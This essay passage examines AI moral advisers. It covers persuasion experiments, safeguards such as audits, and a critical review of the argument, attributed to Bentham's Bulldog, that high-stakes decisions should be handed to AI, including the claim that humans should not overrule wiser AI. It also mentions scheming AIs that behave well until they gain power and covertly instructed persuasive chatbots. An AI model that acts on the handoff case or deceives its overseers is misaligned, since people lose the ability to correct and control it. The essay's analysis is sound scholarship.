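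Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation about basic income at the end moved other participants by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of votes and the hidden campaign about 1 percent, which was too few to distinguish from none. The hidden campaign was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to raise the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40 percent of the people in it never saw a mention of basic income.

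This is reassuring about chatbots used for recipes and spreadsheets, but much less so about moral advisers, because their users bring up moral questions themselves. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to be either positive or balanced about it. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

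### Changing a view and improving it

These experiments show that AI can change people's views, but not that it improves them. When someone changes their mind about a conspiracy theory, researchers can check the new belief against the facts. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save others.

When ChatGPT gave advice without reasons, 77 percent of people agreed with it, whether it favoured or opposed pushing. If a participant says that pushing is right, we can make a good guess about which advice they read, but we learn nothing about whether pushing is right. Similarly, one of Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots made people more utilitarian and the other made them more attached to rules, and these changes can't both be improvements for the same person.

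Philosophers designed these dilemmas to be hard, so strong opposing arguments are easy to find. It would be too pessimistic to conclude from them that arguments never favour the truth. A fairer test would have a chatbot argue to people who know little about the subject, either for a view almost everyone now accepts, such as that slavery is wrong, or for the opposite. The difference in how well it defended the two views would show how much good reasons help.

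Researchers could also look for improvements that don't depend on which side someone ends up on, such as whether the user has dropped a false belief, can explain the opposing view in a way its supporters would accept, or judges their own side by the standard they apply to others. A user could do better on all of these without changing their conclusion. None of the experiments above measured these improvements, and persuasion scores are not a substitute.

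### The test of later endorsement

One way to tell help from manipulation is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. The idea has some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into staying away, she may well be grateful later, and many people would think the friend did the right thing on balance.

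The test fails when the influence that changed someone's view also made them grateful for the change. Suppose a chatbot convinces Anna over several months that putting family first is just a prejudice. When someone asks whether she is glad of the change, she judges by her new standard and says yes. If another chatbot had convinced her that family comes before everything, she would have been glad of that too. If we randomly assigned 1,000 people to one chatbot or the other, and 90 percent of each group approved of how they had changed, their approval would be real but would give us no reason to prefer either chatbot.

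Lyu and colleagues reasonably treat the persistence of the effects they found as a sign of something deeper than superficial agreement. But persistence doesn't rule out manipulation either, because the effects of successful manipulation also last.

Susser and colleagues quote a better standard from the philosopher Allen Wood, who thinks manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse" if they thought clearly and without error. By this standard, Anna would judge how the chatbot influenced her rather than how she turned out, so she could object to one-sided facts or pressure even if she still liked her new view. But someone has to decide what counts as error, and a chatbot could also teach her to distrust her own judgement and rely on its methods instead.

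Anna could avoid that problem by saying in advance which kinds of influence she accepts, before any chatbot has had a chance to change her mind. But people might rule out influences that would correct their moral mistakes. A slaveholder, for example, would probably have refused any conversation that might turn him into an abolitionist.

In the best version of the test, Anna would agree to the method at the start and judge the result afterwards, once she had learned exactly what the chatbot was trying to do, heard the strongest case for her old view, and talked to people who knew her before. If she then rejected the change, that would be a strong sign that something had gone wrong, such as manipulation, but her approval would be only weak evidence that her views had improved.

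This concern may apply less to parents and teachers. They also shape the standards by which children later judge their upbringing, but most children have friends, books and other adults who disagree with their parents. An adviser that someone consults about everything, at any hour, could leave much less room for other influences.

### Safeguards

Telling users what an adviser is for makes its influence more honest, but there is little sign that it makes people more resistant. Labelling the advice about the bridge as ChatGPT's did not significantly weaken its effect, and Tamura's participants knew that the AI was arguing against them. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about its bias. Disclosure does let people avoid the adviser, which is why Velez and colleagues think open persuasion is easier to regulate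 and more likely to drive away a company's customers.

Opposing advisers could help where disclosure doesn't. After one adviser had argued that Anna should give her brother's holiday money to charity, another would make the best case for keeping her promise. This should expose selective use of facts, since each adviser can strengthen its case by mentioning what the other left out. But the order in which they speak could decide the outcome, as it did for Tom. Two advisers from the same company might also leave out the same things.

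Outside auditors could measure influence directly by giving similar people different versions of an adviser and comparing their views afterwards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to persuasive conversations with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and auditors could use a similar design. A simple comparison needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That is about 120 people per group for an effect of 0.36, but nearly 14,000 for an effect of 0.034. Recording everyone's views beforehand reduces these numbers considerably, as it did for Velez and colleagues, but detecting subtle influence will still require large samples.

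Examining the adviser is cheaper than examining its users. Auditors could read its hidden instructions, ask it the same question from opposite sides and check its facts. Hackenburg's team checked more than 466,000 claims, mostly with the help of AI. Auditors would need to repeat their inspections, because a company can rewrite an adviser's instructions overnight. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the remarks were so out of place, but a slight change in which arguments an adviser mentions first would be much harder to spot.

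Users could also have more control, such as choosing which values the adviser starts from, seeing and deleting what it remembers about them, or turning off recommendations on certain subjects. This would help someone like Flora, who knows what she wants from the adviser. It would do less for people who are unsure of themselves or struggle with complicated arguments, and Tamura's results suggest that these people are among the easiest to sway. Some users would also choose whichever adviser flattered them most. Audits seem the most important of these safeguards because they don't depend on users noticing influence that may be invisible from inside a conversation.

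### Companies, governments and uniform views

Companies have several reasons to shape moral advice. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers have an interest in it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. A company might sincerely believe in a policy that also makes its products more acceptable. Advertising creates a cruder conflict of interest. If a restaurant paid Flora's adviser for each customer, the adviser would have an incentive to conclude that the restaurant's chickens had been treated well.

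Manipulation may arise without anyone planning it. Suppose a developer has a system try thousands of replies and keep those that bring users back. The system might learn to make people feel guilty for leaving, although nobody at the company chose that method. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, since the system may have no intentions. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that carelessness is enough for manipulation. On that view, a developer who never checks how the system keeps users coming back is responsible for what it learns.

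A government could do more damage by ordering every adviser in the country to treat some moral questions as settled, or to describe dissent as selfish. People can leave a company's chatbot for a competitor's, but they can't easily leave their country, and the same government may control the auditors. An update to a chatbot's instructions also reaches everyone at once, without the supply chain that might expose covert drug treatment. These are good reasons to separate the power to set an adviser's values from the power to inspect the adviser, and to protect people's right to use foreign or home-made systems.

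Even an adviser with decent values and no hidden aim could make people's moral views too similar. Suppose each user moves a fifth of the way towards the adviser's position. The differences between users then shrink to 80 percent of their former size. After five such moves, the differences are about a third of their original size (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although nobody has changed their mind much at any one time.

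Influence may not build up like this in practice. Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing. Flattering chatbots might instead leave everyone more attached to the views they began with. But billions of conversations with a few systems could produce effects that an eight-week experiment is too short to detect.

Agreement can be good, as it is now that nearly everyone condemns slavery. But people reached that view through argument between many independent critics, some of whom seemed eccentric or dangerous at the time. If most people in 1750 had consulted the same AI adviser, trained on the books of the day, it might have talked many of those critics out of their doubts. Using several companies' models would help only a little if they mostly agree, as Madur's five models did. Advisers would protect better against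 this by telling users when serious people disagree and presenting minority views at full strength, including views the developer thinks are wrong.

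## Keeping pace with AI, or handing decisions over to it

Changing minds by open argument takes time. The Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade first met in London in 1787, and Parliament did not vote to end slavery in most of the British Empire until 1833. If AI keeps adding to human power at its present rate, people may not have 46 years to settle the next question of that size.

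### How fast would reflection have to be?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, the chips sold each quarter would provide about 10,000 times as much computing power at the end of a ten-year moral debate as at the start. If AI tools let people complete the same debate in one year, they would provide only about 2.5 times as much.

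The comparison illustrates the problem well but is a poor measure of it. The number of doublings depends on which trend is used. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would give 17 doublings in ten years. Neither trend is likely to last that long, because buyers would run out of money and electricity. What AI can do also depends on more than computing power, and 10,000 times as much computing power would not create 10,000 times as many moral questions.

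We also can't tell from the number of doublings whether people will reach a conclusion before someone takes a step that can't be undone. The Chicago scientists wrote their report five weeks before the first atomic test, so even a very quick public debate would have been too slow. A society that takes a century to decide against factory farming can still close the farms, but that won't help the animals that have already lived in them.

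The one-year figure assumes that AI can shorten every part of a debate. The American consultation on allocating kidneys took many years. Software could have drafted proposals and summarised comments in days, but doctors and patient groups would still have needed time to trust each other, and measuring how patients fare over five years would still have taken five years. But the same chips that increase human power can also run AI advisers, so reflection can speed up too.

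### Buying time

One response is to delay irreversible steps. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then hold a long reflection on what kind of future would be best. The philosopher William MacAskill has defended the same idea. Both think humanity would lose little by waiting, compared with what is at stake. If civilisation could last ten million years, a pause of 1,000 years would take a ten-thousandth of that time.

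The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 blog post. He pointed out that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, nobody voted for car-based cities, but few countries could now afford to rebuild them. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could make it last forever.

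Hanson's objection is strong against a freeze lasting centuries but weaker against a short delay of a few specific steps. *For A Deep Reflection*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and argues that AI could do much of the intellectual work quickly. A shorter reflection would need less policing. But rival companies and governments would still all have to hold back, and each might gain by going ahead alone, as each fishing fleet did.

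MacAskill has since proposed a less demanding goal, "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a very good future, whatever that future looks like. Such a society would probably have a low risk of catastrophe, many competing moral views and enough freedom to change course. People could work towards viatopia without first agreeing on what the future should look like, but they may still disagree about what counts as being on track. For example, someone who thinks animal suffering is the worst thing in the world would not consider a peaceful, tolerant society on track if it were full of factory farms.

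In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) suggests that a citizens' assembly could slow AI development if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of governments and AI companies. A delay it authorized would be more legitimate than one companies arranged among themselves. But the recommendations of local assemblies are often not carried out, and this assembly would need powerful governments to enforce its decisions on companies that those governments may want to win the AI race.

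### Speeding up wisdom

If people can't slow the growth of power, they could try to make wisdom grow faster. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Chris Leong proposed aiming for a "wisdom explosion". The term is a variation on "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. In Leong's version, AI advisers help people make wiser decisions, including decisions about how to build the next advisers. Leong hoped reckless developers would be less interested in a race for wisdom than in one for raw capability.

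How far such a process can improve people's judgement depends on how much each round adds. Suppose the first adviser improves it by 10 points on some scale, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 20 points, which is 10/(1 − 0.5). If each adds 90 percent as much as the one before, the limit is 100 points, and if each adds more than the last, there is no limit. Nobody has a scale for measuring this. The process could also multiply mistakes, because people who confuse flattery with wisdom would choose a more flattering adviser each time.

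Also in 2024, the research group AI Impacts ran an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes. The organisers argued that advanced AI would create many unfamiliar, high-stakes situations, and that good choices would come to depend on how well AI could think about those situations. AI systems have since made major breakthroughs in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof, but philosophy has no such check. A later guest post from Forethought on whether AI can do philosophy calls this lack the biggest part of the challenge.

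One entry, Oscar Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs "wise"*, took the opposite side. People often call someone wise for making good judgements they can't fully explain. An AI with that quality would be hard to check and easy to defer to, so it may be safer to build systems that set out their reasoning step by step. That is good advice for designers, but a weak reason to leave a powerful AI with poor judgement. Visible reasoning also helps only if people examine it, which Landes and colleagues' participants mostly failed to do.

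### The argument for handoff

Handoff means transferring high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that this is the best future to aim for. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which published it in June as a personal guest post.

The argument starts with the claim that an AI could in principle be much more compassionate and honest than any human, because evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can build AI with moral aims. Bentham's Bulldog adds that AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people. The first claim is plausible, but the second looks weak given the evidence on sycophancy, since a model that tells both the teenager and the mother that they did nothing wrong is being nice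 without being fair to either of them.

The next premise is that AI will be more intelligent. A world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would face hard practical problems. Groups might waste the resources of space by competing for them, and a small group might be able to threaten an entire civilisation. Greater intelligence would help with these problems, but only if the virtue premise also holds. As Russell said of human skill, having more of it makes matters worse when the ends are bad.

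The last premise is that some threats may develop faster than any person can decide what to do. This is convincing for a cyberattack that spreads in seconds, but less so for the decisions that Bentham's Bulldog considers most important, which concern how to use distant parts of the universe. Spacecraft would take a very long time to get there, so people would usually have time to think first.

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that revise their values through moral argument rather than preserve today's values. Past societies accepted slavery, torture and unnecessary wars, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. The essay compares three futures: one that follows the correct moral values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable values, and one that nobody steers. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the best future,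 and that the unguided future is worth less than a tenth of the compromise. By these guesses, if people keep control but leave the future unguided, they will lose more than 99 percent of what it could have been worth. The figures are not based on data, and they depend on value continuing to grow with the number of happy minds, which many philosophers dispute.

The best part of the argument is its explanation of why advice alone might not be enough. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat, as the surveys of ethics professors also suggest. Governments would probably ignore unwelcome moral advice from an AI, such as to spend heavily on reducing the suffering of wild animals. Handoff would avoid this problem of weak motivation. The essay compares letting humans overrule a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But Carlsen has won thousands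 of games, and there is no comparable record to show that an AI is wiser about morality.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only if AIs met six conditions, each of which raises a problem.

| Condition | What AIs would have to show | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence, from their behaviour or inner workings, that they are not scheming | A scheming AI has reason to behave well until it has power |
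| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth and more skill than the best human philosophers | Less skilled humans would have to judge this |
| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising their values | They might revise away the values that made people trust them |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Bad values can be stable too |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before taking over most of them | The greater their superiority, the less people can follow their reasoning |
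| Testing | Success in low-stakes work such as running a company, then a period of advising people on high-stakes decisions | An AI that does well under supervision might act differently without it |

These conditions make the proposal much more cautious than its title suggests. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current models lack the necessary coherence.

### Votes, rights and unfamiliar values

An obvious objection to handoff is that it would take decisions away from the people they affect. Bentham's Bulldog replies that digital minds, meaning AIs with experiences of their own, could one day vastly outnumber humans, so keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings. In an interview with Forethought, the author discussed several forms handoff could take, including electing AI representatives and giving digital minds political rights. Another suggestion is a deal in which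 humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens elsewhere. Finally, democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions, which would explain why few people object to children having no vote.

The argument from numbers depends on digital minds being conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. Giving every copy of an AI a vote would also create a new way to take power, since a company that ran 60 million copies of one AI could win every election in a country with 50 million human voters. The comparison with children is weak too, because children grow up and get the vote. The deal over the solar system is better, but the AIs would have to keep to it after becoming much stronger than the humans.

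A related worry is that reflection might lead AIs to values that people find repellent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human values will change a great deal over thousands of years anyway. If there are objective moral truths, a better-informed version of you would care about them, just as it would refuse a drink you did not know was poisoned. If there are none, the AIs should follow a compromise among the views people would reach after ideal reflection.

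But a thirsty person already wants to avoid poison and lacks only a fact, while someone who loves their family more than strangers may not lack any facts. The compromise also has Tom's problem, because the AIs would have to choose the order in which people heard the arguments. Even if values change anyway, it matters who changes them. People whose grandchildren persuade them to give up a prejudice have taken part in the change, but people who live under an AI's new rules may not have.

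### Consent, lock-in and trust

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this. People who share human values but have never seen a superintelligence would have to judge its motives, which is the most severe form of the bootstrapping problem.

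Bentham's Bulldog expects that in 500 years people will either know whether they solved alignment or be dead. But survival would show only that the AI did not want to kill everyone, not that it had good values. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests requiring AIs from several companies to agree before governments act on their plans. That would make it harder for one company to seize power, but systems with similar training might make the same moral mistake.

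Handing power to AI could also be irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule can lock in terrible institutions too, and proposes a legal procedure for people to take back control if the handoff came too early. The risks are still unequal, because humans who keep power now can hand it over later, whereas a superintelligent AI that no longer wanted to share power could ignore the procedure.

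Some objections to handing decisions over to AI would remain even if the AI were perfectly trustworthy. If it closed every factory farm overnight, farmers and voters could reasonably object that they had no say, even if the decision was right. Deciding for themselves is also part of how people develop judgement and live lives that are their own. The case for letting people decide is strongest when the decision is about their own lives, and weaker when it is about the fate of animals or future generations, who have no say under human rule either.

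Rejecting handoff does not by itself provide an alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the other plans, apart from not building superintelligent AI, are either worse or too unstable to last. One of these plans, from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, is to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that humans stay in charge. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

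### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He later published a version of the lecture, as a personal view, in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026).

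The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Mills also quoted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in February had described "life-critical, safety-critical cases" as ones to turn over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI had also defended human agency. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

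Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that greater efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI a terrible idea but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepted that people may need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

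Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so his stated position is close to Amodei's. Axios stood by its report. Amodei cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has said in public for years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds support for handover in Amodei's writing and more explicit support in other Anthropic leaders' statements.

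None of these statements came from a neutral party. The executives sell competing products, and Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had gone public only the week before. We cannot tell from the anonymous sources how many employees favour handoff. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful but hard to apply, since an AI that assigns hospital beds, for example, is completing a task but also deciding which patients wait.

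### When assistance turns into handoff

Assisted reflection is meant to make people wiser, while handoff is meant to make decisions wiser and may leave people as they were. Suppose a health minister must choose whether to fund an expensive cancer drug or more home care. A Socratic assistant would question her reasons and show her the best case for the other side. She would then decide, defend her choice in parliament and perhaps do better next year. Under handoff, an AI would make the choice. This might save more lives, and it would not depend on her having the courage to act. But if the system failed a year later, she would be no better prepared to make the choice herself.

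Keeping pace with AI can turn into handing decisions over to it without anybody deciding that it should. Suppose the minister spends 40 hours a week reviewing 160 recommendations from an AI, or 15 minutes on each. If the number of recommendations doubles every nine months, after three years she will have 2,560 a week and 56 seconds for each. She can still legally reject any of them, but she no longer has time to work out which ones she should reject. Dependence on the system would make this worse, because her staff would get less and less practice at working without it.

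Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handoff would include some deliberate steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. But by the time a parliament voted on that, its members might already rely on AI for most of what they knew about it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that before long "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". This loss of understanding may happen first at AI companies. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. Mowshowitz describes a proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that companies tell the government how much of such work they have automated.

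Governments could also test whether humans are really in control. They could have officials decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation, which would keep the officials in practice and show how often they disagree with it. They could also plant errors among the recommendations, much as airport authorities test screeners with fake weapons. If the minister's staff caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the AI would still be an assistant, but if they caught only five, decisions would already have been handed over to it, regardless of who had the legal authority to make them.
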